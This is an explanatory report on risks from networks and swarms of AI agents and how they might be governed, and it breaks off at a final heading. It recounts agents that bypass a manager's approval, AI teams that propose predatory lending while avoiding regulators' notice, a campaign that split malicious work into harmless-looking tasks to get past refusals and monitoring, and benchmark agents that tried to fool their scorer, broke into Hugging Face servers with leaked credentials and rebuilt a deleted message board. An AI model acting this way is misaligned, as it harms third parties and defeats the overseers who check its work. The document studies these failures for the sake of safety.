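A network that grows by itself has no release date and no developer responsible for testing the whole, so it could gain abilities its members lack without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but no single member can, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. They also suggest confining agents to controlled markets.

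### Would the patchwork still come first?

Part of this case is already out of date. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR, a group that measures AI abilities, reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. One agent can now search the web, read company filings and run code, so the financial report no longer needs four agents.

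This weakens the claim about which comes first. The more a single model can do, the fewer gaps there are for other agents to fill, and a model that is general by itself makes a patchwork unnecessary. The cost argument holds up better, because a company may still prefer ten cheap specialists to one expensive generalist.

A second route to collective ability doesn't depend on gaps. Copies of one capable model have the same skills, so they can't complement one another as the four agents do, but they can work on many things at once and share what they find. According to Tomašev and colleagues, such a group would have advantages over a human organisation because its members can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can deal with all of them directly, without layers of managers. On this route, groups would become more powerful as their members did, and the best group could stay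 ahead of the best single agent indefinitely.

### Two million agents, and then 45

Putting many agents in one place isn't enough. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, studied Moltbook, the social network for agents, which had more than two million members. They counted the network as collectively intelligent if

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is how well agent i does alone on task x, and g is how well the group does when its members interact in the way that I describes. In words, the group has to beat its best member.

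The researchers posted tasks from accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents. Some were very hard exam questions, some required readers to combine facts from several comments, and some only asked agents to continue a count. On the exam questions, the network did far worse than a single leading model. Most posts got no reply, even when the task was counting. Agents that did reply often combined the facts correctly, so the main problem was that agents rarely read or answered one another. This fits the patchwork hypothesis, which requires agents to be connected as well as numerous, but it also shows that a large group of agents can fall far short of a working network.

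The inequality can also hold when agents don't cooperate. If two agents each find ten faults in a program, with no overlap, they find 20 in total even if neither reads the other's work. Measuring what cooperation adds requires comparing agents that cooperate with agents that put in the same effort separately.

Anthropic made roughly this comparison in its August 2026 study. It told 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each searching an assigned part of the code. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview. Effort is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The last two rows come from dividing the figures above them.

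| | Cooperating agents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core code | roughly 200,000 | about 310,000 |

The first row makes cooperation look almost 13 times as good, but the cooperating agents used four times as many tokens. They could also search anywhere, while the separate agents had to concentrate on each program's core code. About half of the 266 flaws lay outside that code. Anthropic judges that within the core code the two methods cost about the same per flaw. The remaining difference in the table could be luck, since the separate agents found so few flaws.

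This corrected comparison may be slightly unfair to the cooperating agents, because their token count includes tokens spent outside the core code. A better experiment would include separate agents that were free to search anywhere. Without such agents, it's unclear how much of the advantage came from the forum and how much from the freedom to look in easier places.

The two methods found only 12 flaws in common. The cooperating agents missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite using far more tokens, so a company that wanted to find as many flaws as possible would do well to use both methods. The cooperating agents also built tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this will eventually beat separate searching. They found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so there is no clear sign that they sped up as they learned, although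 easy flaws may have been running out at the same time. The members' own ability clearly mattered. A swarm running on the less capable Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

Anderson argues that cooperation would help more in a real attack. Attackers have limited time before defenders respond, so they gain from doing many things at once, even if each takes as many tokens as before. An intrusion may also require several flaws in sequence, and one agent can tell another what to look for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used methods that others had posted. Counting tokens per flaw leaves out both advantages.

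### Agents that accept correction, in a group that does not

A group can also do things its members would refuse to do. Anderson cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide the work into tasks that each looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents. As a result, neither the model's refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped the campaign.

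That case needed a human attacker, but a group can also lose a safety property through its members' own reasoning. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this for corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off.

In their example, a firm has two possible advertising campaigns and an agent in charge of each. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap it. The manager knows how much profit each campaign would bring but sometimes makes mistakes. She approves a campaign worth u with probability eᵘ/(eᵘ + 1), so she would approve one worth 1 about 73% of the time.

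A lone agent doesn't know u, but believes that u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If it asks, the manager will probably stop a bad campaign, but she may also stop a good one. With a manager this error-prone, asking is the best choice if μ lies between −σ²/2 and σ²/2, so an agent that is unsure enough will ask. Each agent here believes that its own campaign has a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 1. The upper limit is then 0.5, so each would ask if there were no other campaign.

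Now suppose both campaigns are possible. If both run, they share a budget, and the firm makes 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is also pessimistic about the other's campaign and gives it a mean of −0.48. The table shows the profit agent 1 expects, then the profit agent 2 expects. The firm's actual profit is the same for both, but their beliefs differ. Scrapping a campaign is never the best choice, so the table omits it.

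| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If agent 2 asks, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from asking, so it launches. Agent 2 would be willing to ask if agent 1 did, but once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. Both bypass the manager, and each expects less than if both had asked.

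This happens because asking now carries a new risk. If agent 2 has launched and agent 1 asks, the manager may decide to run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1's campaign changes the firm's profit by 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Under agent 1's beliefs, this change has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit for asking is 0.16, well below the mean. Agent 1 asked before because it was uncertain, and sharing the budget has reduced that uncertainty much more than the profit it expects to add.

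If the profits simply added up, agent 1's campaign would contribute u₁ whatever agent 2 did, so agent 1 would make the same decision as when it was alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of agents would then remain corrigible. A small departure from additivity can break this guarantee. If running both campaigns brought an extra 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 would have an effective mean of 0.55 and stop asking. An agent with a mean of 0.1 would still ask, so a change this small puts only agents already close to the limit at risk.

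The result also depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always chose the most profitable option, asking could never be worse than launching, because it would only give her more options. The agents are corrigible only in the sense that they ask because they calculate that they will gain by it. The proof doesn't apply to an agent that follows a firm rule to ask regardless of what it expects to gain. The agents in the model also can't talk to each other or change their beliefs.

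Talking to each other would help the agents in some cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. Each agent gets 6 if both consult people first and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts at once, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does better by consulting people if it expects the other to do the same, so a believable promise to consult would be enough to get both to do it. In the advertising example a promise would fail, because agent 1 gains by launching even when it is certain agent 2 will ask.

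### Organisations of agents and their ethics

Experiments with language models have found a similar ethical gap between groups and their members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten of the tasks asked for business proposals and came from cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. The other two asked for software, one to recommend news articles and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

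In one example from Shen and colleagues, AI agents wrote proposals for a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent recognised that the most profitable approach was predatory lending and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed to find customers in low-income areas and offer them loans that refinanced automatically, and included a plan to attract less attention from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

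Single agents refused more often than teams did, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. When an agent in a team refused, the other members stopped emailing it. Refusals explain only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams on the business proposals. Excluding refusals narrows the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals also gave teams lower marks, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

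Dividing the work seems to have been one cause. An agent that only searched the web or projected revenue had little reason to think about the borrowers, whereas a single agent working alone saw the whole problem. The other cause was that agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails about ethics and then left the senders out of later conversations. In the news task, one agent devised a method that maximised misinformation, and a second approved it even though it had written a more balanced one. This is largely a coordination failure, since an agent on the team had often noticed the problem.

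The tasks do bias the comparison. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which business success and ethics conflict, so a team that is simply better at the assigned job will tend to score worse on ethics. Some teams, however, used their wider search to find proposals with high ethics scores and moderate business scores.

The gap also depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the business proposals and almost disappeared in the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, in GPT-4.1's case because single agents already scored low. The study shows that better training of individual agents can fix the problem in one task and leave it unchanged in another, but it doesn't establish that teams are usually less ethical than their members.

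### Can tests of one agent predict the group?

Testing individual agents is still useful, but the tests have to include other agents' behaviour. Whether agent 1 launches its campaign when agent 2 has already launched is a fact about agent 1, so a tester could find it out without running both agents together. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a general version of this method. Researchers describe a social situation to a model many times, record how often it gives each response, and use those frequencies to calculate what a population would do. Recent studies have made successful predictions this way.

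*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction between agents can strengthen a model's bias, reverse it, or create one that the model didn't have alone. These effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents, so a trial with five agents may be a poor guide to a deployment with 50.

### Do rogue swarms become more ambitious?

Such predictions are hardest for groups that nobody planned. Anderson argues that rogue swarms, groups of agents that work together towards something their developers did not allow, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. He calls a goal ambitious if it takes a lot of computing power, access or help to achieve. He gives three mechanisms, which he calls formation, drift and selection, and says the attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence for the claim.

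Formation concerns which agents start a swarm. An agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. In the Hugging Face case, agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, as Anderson's account predicts. But their goal, getting the answers to a test, was modest. The incident therefore supports the claim that agents seek help when they are stuck, but provides little evidence about whether ambitious goals make them more likely to do so.

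Anderson expects the link between ambition and starting a swarm to strengthen as agents improve, because only the most ambitious goals will still leave them stuck. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 1,000 has an ambitious goal, and that half of these agents and 5% of ordinary agents get stuck and recruit others. Ambitious agents are then ten times as likely to start a swarm, but they start only about 1% of all swarms. If the figure for ordinary agents fell to 0.05%, ambitious agents would start about half of all swarms. But people tend to give better agents harder work, so ordinary agents may keep getting stuck.

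Drift would happen inside a swarm. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, those with more ambitious goals have more reason to persuade others, so ambitious goals should spread. Anderson calls this step more speculative, and the Hugging Face swarm did not drift but kept to its test answers throughout. He adds that nobody knows whether ambitious goals are more persuasive than modest ones when agents try equally often to spread them. Experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues give some reason to doubt that ambitious goals would spread, since harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones and some ideas lost their original purpose along the way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more worried, and writes in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that agents can more easily develop misaligned goals when they invent their own ways to communicate. This is an opinion about where things are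 heading, and he offers no measurement of drift.

OpenAI once deleted the agents' message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Anderson infers that clean-ups, deliberate or accidental, select for the swarms that are most persistent and best hidden, "and thus more ambitious". But a persistent, well-hidden swarm need not be ambitious. This one pursued a modest goal very persistently, and a swarm with modest aims may be easier to hide. The agents may also have rebuilt the board because they still faced the same obstacle, which would not require any selection among swarms. Anderson also suggests that accounts of such incidents will enter future training data and teach later models to form swarms, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

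Formation is therefore the best supported of the three mechanisms, and even there the evidence is for only half of it.

According to an older argument, a collective should be less goal-directed than a single system that could do the same work, because its members may have different goals while a single system can direct all its ability toward one. This doesn't directly contradict Anderson, because he compares a swarm with the agents that formed it. A swarm could have more ambitious goals than its average member and still pursue them less effectively than one equally able system would.

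How much the members' goals conflict depends on how similar the members are. Copies of one model with the same task may pursue much the same goal, which would make the group more like a single agent. Copies with conflicting instructions may work against each other, as Anthropic's three did over the programming language. Competition can also make a divided group more dangerous, just as rival companies may together do damage that none of them wants. A group may also be harder to correct by retraining, because when it fails at a shared task, its developer may not be able to tell which member's behaviour needs to change.

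## Governance failure: responsibility, oversight and competitive pressure

When a group of agents causes harm and the developer can't tell which agent to correct, it may be just as hard to tell which company or official should have prevented the harm. Networks of agents create three governance problems: tests cover one model at a time, several companies share responsibility for one outcome, and people can't keep up with the agents they oversee.

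### Tests that stop at the model

Most safety work on the most capable AI happens before a developer releases a model. The developer tests what the model can do, adds safeguards and publishes the results. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this model-level governance. It assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the data and computing power used to train it.

That assumption weakens when people add things to a finished model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools for browsing and debugging code, and became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. A developer can test some additions, but not everything outsiders will build. Groups of agents also have effects that no single product has. Goemans and colleagues write that evaluating a model in isolation can't assess miscoordination,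 conflict or collusion. They concede that many of the most impressive additions have used the best models or nearly the best, so testing models remains useful, but they want other checks as well.

Testers could also evaluate agents together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, so they would have to guess which ones matter most. Twenty agents from different companies form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an update to one agent changes 19 of the pairs.

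### Who answers for a chain of agents

Suppose a café owner tells her AI assistant to order 50 kilograms of nut-free flour. The assistant runs on one company's model, but a second company built and sells the assistant. It posts the order on a marketplace, where a third company's purchasing agent takes the job and creates a subagent to compare prices. The marketplace's order form has no field for allergens, so the assistant writes "nut-free" in the comments. The purchasing agent passes the form to the subagent without the comments. The subagent buys the cheapest flour, which comes from a mill that also grinds almonds, and a customer at the café has a severe allergic reaction.

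Everyone involved has a defence. The model's developer can point out that the model interpreted the order correctly, and the assistant's maker can show that "nut-free" was in the comments. The marketplace published its form, so anyone could see what it left out. The purchasing company can show that its subagent followed the instructions it had. The mill labelled the flour accurately. The café owner gave a clear order, though she could have read the label. These defences can all be true because nobody was responsible for checking that a safety requirement was passed on at every handover.

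Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework covers four practices that become harder with many agents: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. The flour order mostly illustrates problems with the first two. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and people whose actions produced it. Here investigators would have to reconstruct how the order was placed from several companies' records, and in other cases there is no single faulty step. Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from someone entitled to give it. The café owner never agreed to buy flour that might contain nuts, but the subagent wasn't told about that limit.

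Reid and colleagues conclude that every agent should have an identifiable party responsible for it. Dismissing or suing an agent achieves nothing, so a deterrent has to apply to a person or a company. But if each agent in the chain has its own responsible party, the customer still has to pursue several companies, each of which can blame the next.

Tomašev and colleagues see a precedent in company law, which holds a firm liable as a whole, so the victim doesn't have to find the employee at fault. This would work well if one firm ran the whole chain, but the flour order crossed several firms, and no single firm is liable for them all. Tomašev and colleagues also propose insurance, with premiums that depend on how risky an agent's job is. An insurer could pay the customer before anyone had established who was to blame, and could refuse to cover agents that drop safety requirements.

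### Human overseers at machine speed

The OpenAI swarm that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or about 500 a minute. Someone reading ten messages a minute for eight hours a day would need about 560 working days to read them all. If an alarm flagged only 1% of the messages, a single overseer would still have to judge about five a minute, or one every 12 seconds.

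Reid and colleagues therefore recommend relying more on guardrails that act without waiting for a person, such as limits on what an agent can do. For example, software can enforce a spending cap as fast as the agents act. People still have to choose the cap, but they can do so in advance, without rushing.

Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person can realistically say no. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presents a scenario in which two hostile countries use AI systems to watch for attacks. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other officials retaliate, following public instructions to do so whenever their system reports an attack. In both versions, a false alarm starts a catastrophic war. Overseers may also not understand what they are looking at, as when OpenAI deleted its agents' message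 board without realising what it was.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

A company that closes these gaps alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Critch argues that such competition can keep a harmful process going no matter which agents fill the roles, and he calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

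His main example is the "production web". Companies adopt AI to manage their staff, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

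Critch tells this story several times with different details. In one version managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In a third, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so the strict countries loosen their rules or fall behind. The ending is always the same because competition rewards whoever automates further. If that is right, retraining or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, since a rival would take its place. Critch still thinks work on individual systems is valuable, but he also wants people to reduce the competitive pressure.

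Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the story gives no reason why the machines stop serving their owners. If each company's AI worked for its shareholders, the companies would still automate, trade and invest, but people would receive the proceeds. An AI chief executive loyal to its board would also warn the board of a coming disaster. Christiano concluded that the story depends on AI failing to do what its owners want, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

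He also doubted that looking after people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. Suppose companies reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on its human owners. If all of them earn the same return, then once the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the generous company's share of it is

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

times what it was. It has lost about a third of its share (Christiano's own rough figure was half) and is still nearly 7,000 times richer than before.

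Critch replied with a story in which an automated chief executive at first regularly checks its decisions with the board. The board finds that this slows the company down and tells the AI to stop asking. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this. Every company's board wishes the others would stop giving up oversight in this way, but they fail to reach an agreement. People lose control even though the AI has followed its instructions throughout. Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its owners content from day to day, while drifting away from what they really want, is a central example of misalignment.

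This is partly a dispute about what "aligned" means, but it also depends on the factual question of how much human attention it takes to keep an AI on course. If a fast AI can stay faithful to its owners without regular meetings, boards don't have to give up control to stay competitive, and better alignment would prevent most of the harm. If it needs constant attention, the companies that provide it will be at a disadvantage, and they will need an agreement or a law that binds them all.

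Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, argued that a few powerful governments could stop the process, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. This is a good reply to the end of Critch's story, when everyone's life is at stake, but it is less convincing about the middle, when people are getting richer and no single step looks alarming. Critch gave at least a 10% chance to a race to the bottom between two or more cultures causing human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single power. These are personal estimates that he didn't derive from a model.

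### Races between developers

Critch counts a race in which AI companies cut their safety standards as another agent-agnostic process, though he notes that competition has sometimes raised standards instead.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

In a simple model of competitive pressure, each of N developers gains g by racing and causes a total harm H, which is split equally among them. A selfish developer races if g > H/N, but if they all race, they are all worse off when g < H. If g is 10 and H is 30, two developers would both hold back, because each would bear 15 of the harm it caused. Six developers would all race, because each would bear only 5 of its own harm. But each would also bear 5 from each of its five rivals, and would end up with 10 − 30 = −20.

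This model suits pollution better than extinction, because a developer that might kill everyone, including its own staff, faces the same loss however many competitors it has. It might still race because it expects the others to, but then it would prefer to hold back if it could trust them to do the same. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races both as prisoner's dilemmas and as trust problems of this kind. Developers facing a trust problem need only good evidence that their rivals are holding back, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties.

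Dasdan's index of how severe such problems are, which he calls heuristic, ranks advanced AI above climate change and nuclear weapons. His theorems are computer-checked, but they show only what follows from certain payoffs. The disagreement is over whether real developers face those payoffs.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improves only gradually and no AI plots to take power. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. People also steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy.

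If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers who aren't needed can't usefully strike, and they have less money to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to represent its citizens. The systems also affect one another, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to change laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to influence what happens to them, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

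They give several reasons why companies would go along with this. Firms that insist on close human supervision may be slower than their rivals. Developers can copy an AI worker, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If students think that AI will soon do all translation, fewer of them will learn languages, and the shortage of translators will lead companies to turn to AI sooner.

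Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, it treats technology as the force that drives history and shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so the path could branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect it to be hard because the pressures reinforce one another and AI gives states new power over what people believe. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline look less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. He also warns that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict.

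Christiano's objection applies here too, since owners whose AI serves them faithfully would keep their influence. It is less reassuring for people who live on wages and own no shares. Governments could redistribute the profits, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might then stay rich in absolute terms while machines made most of the decisions. They would still consider that an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares mainly about living standards may not agree that it is a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

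### Markets with guarded borders

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, want agents to work in sandbox markets. These are controlled environments with few, guarded connections to the internet, banks and critical infrastructure. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record of its actions. Before taking on high-stakes work, it would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests building an agent's reputation from digital credentials, much like professional licences. Several bodies would issue these credentials, and an auditor could check them.

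One proposal is that the market would also charge agents a tiny tax on each interaction, so that they pay for the trouble they cause. In Anthropic's experiment with the overloaded job system, one run had 2.4 million requests. A tax of a tenth of a cent per request would have come to $2,400, or about $20 per accepted job. An agent that asked twice and waited would have paid a fifth of a cent. If activity became dangerously fast, circuit breakers would first slow down particular agents and then, if necessary, pause the whole market.

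Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the market. It is useful only if it affects the outside world, but harm can get out through every connection. A capable group of agents could manipulate the people who are supposed to approve important actions, or overwhelm them with requests. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Certificates might let careful agents charge more, but the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance. Agents may also learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so the overseers would have to keep some thresholds secret. Whoever runs the market has great power over it, so people or the agents themselves may try to capture the operator.

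A record that every seller can read might also help sellers collude, since Anthropic's pricing agents used a public list to match one another's prices. Giving only auditors access to the full record would reduce that risk. Many of the proposed measures don't exist yet in a usable form, and the case for them rests mostly on comparisons with financial markets.

### Rules that don't depend on the agent's goodwill

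*Institutional AI* warns that training and written instructions may not constrain an agent once it benefits from ignoring them. It proposes a "governance graph", which sets out who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence. Monitors apply rewards and penalties while the agents are working, so that even an agent that doesn't care about the rules benefits from obeying them.

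A companion paper to *Institutional AI* tested this on sellers that decide how much of each product to supply. Language models had earlier divided the market between them in this set-up. The paper compared no governance, a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and enforcement of the rules as the agents traded. The agents divided the market less under enforcement than under either of the other two conditions. This is evidence that an enforced rule works better than one that is only written down, at least in a simulation where the researchers control the whole market and know what honest competition would look like.

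A real monitor would make more mistakes. Take the four sellers who could each earn 150 a round by holding the price at 16, and almost nothing by competing. Suppose the monitor imposes a fine F on a colluding seller with probability q each round, and on an honest one by mistake with probability p. Colluding is then worth 150 − qF and competing about −pF, so the fine works only if

F > 150/(q − p).

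If the monitor catches 10% of colluders and wrongly fines 2% of honest sellers, F has to exceed 1,875. An honest seller would then lose an average of 37.5 a round to mistaken fines, with hardly any profit to pay them from. *Institutional AI* points out that agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking prices and product descriptions, which would reduce q further.

### Agents from different organisations

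Markets and enforced rules both need somebody with authority over all the agents. The framework by Reid and colleagues also covers cases where nobody has that authority. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. The table applies the tiers to the flour order.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | What could have protected the café's customer |
|---|---|---|
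| Singular governance | One organisation that runs every agent | It adds an allergen field and checks each handover |
| Federated governance | Organisations that accept shared rules, for example on a marketplace | The marketplace rejects any order that has lost a safety requirement |
| Open environment | Nobody, though some may adopt voluntary standards | The café's assistant treats the flour as unsafe until it has checked the label |

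A company that discovers it is in the third tier learns that buying a better agent won't be enough.

The framework lists possible controls but doesn't prescribe any, and it makes no policy recommendations. It also leaves out failures caused by people breaking rules they agreed to. Several of its controls depend on things that are still missing, such as standards for agent identity and good methods for testing agents together. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but they also report that customers' agents are starting to use services that companies built for people. A company could therefore end up dealing with unknown agents without choosing to.

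### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. Goemans and colleagues count the Act, along with laws in California and New York, among the many rules that focus on the developers of leading models. They add that the code of practice under the Act requires monitoring after release, which might catch some failures between agents.

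The Act doesn't clearly cover interactions between agents. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk from a swarm that breaks into computer systems could meet that definition if the swarm's abilities come from a leading model. The traffic jam and the flour order probably wouldn't, because far less capable agents could have caused both. A developer could include other companies' agents in its risk assessment, but its duties concern its own model.

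President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some.

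By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The companies must also produce a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Minimum control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

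The accord could help with agents that belong to a single company. An auditor with enough access could examine how a developer's own swarms behave, as well as the model they run on. But each auditor works for one company and monitors that company's models, so none has an obvious reason to test an OpenAI agent and a Google agent together.

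## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026: one incident, three readings

The most serious known incident caused by a group of AI agents involved only one company's agents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI's technical report calls it the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation. No person told the agents to attack, and OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

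### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. OpenAI uses it to measure how dangerous a model could be. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw couldn't be used to break in. The test's makers estimate that this affects 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%).

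On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a makeshift message board and asked whether anyone had an idea. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found the others, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

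Most of them were stuck. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents were trying to pass tasks that they couldn't solve honestly. They soon had correct answers but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted the answers. Instead, they spent days looking for a general way to fool the scorer, and some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

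On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read private data. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to help, and about 700 eventually took part. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

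### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the board's first message, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the second agent began directing others. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed part of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the second agent. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face.

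The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could own a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding, and another agent considered whether breaking the one-writer-per-file rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It announced a countdown, received no veto and took over. The owner later returned and thanked it.

At other times the rules had little effect. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

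Some agents risked their own tasks to help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that might end their run. One volunteer announced its experiment and never posted again, and the others warned against repeating it.

Volunteers often gave up less in these sacrifices than it seems, because many thought they had already ruined their own chance of passing. One agent that still had a very large budget rated its own prospects as "maybe already near zero" and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another agent had proposed a kind of risky experiment but called off its own attempt minutes before the attempt would have finished, because it judged the danger to its task too great.

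### Why agents joined the attack

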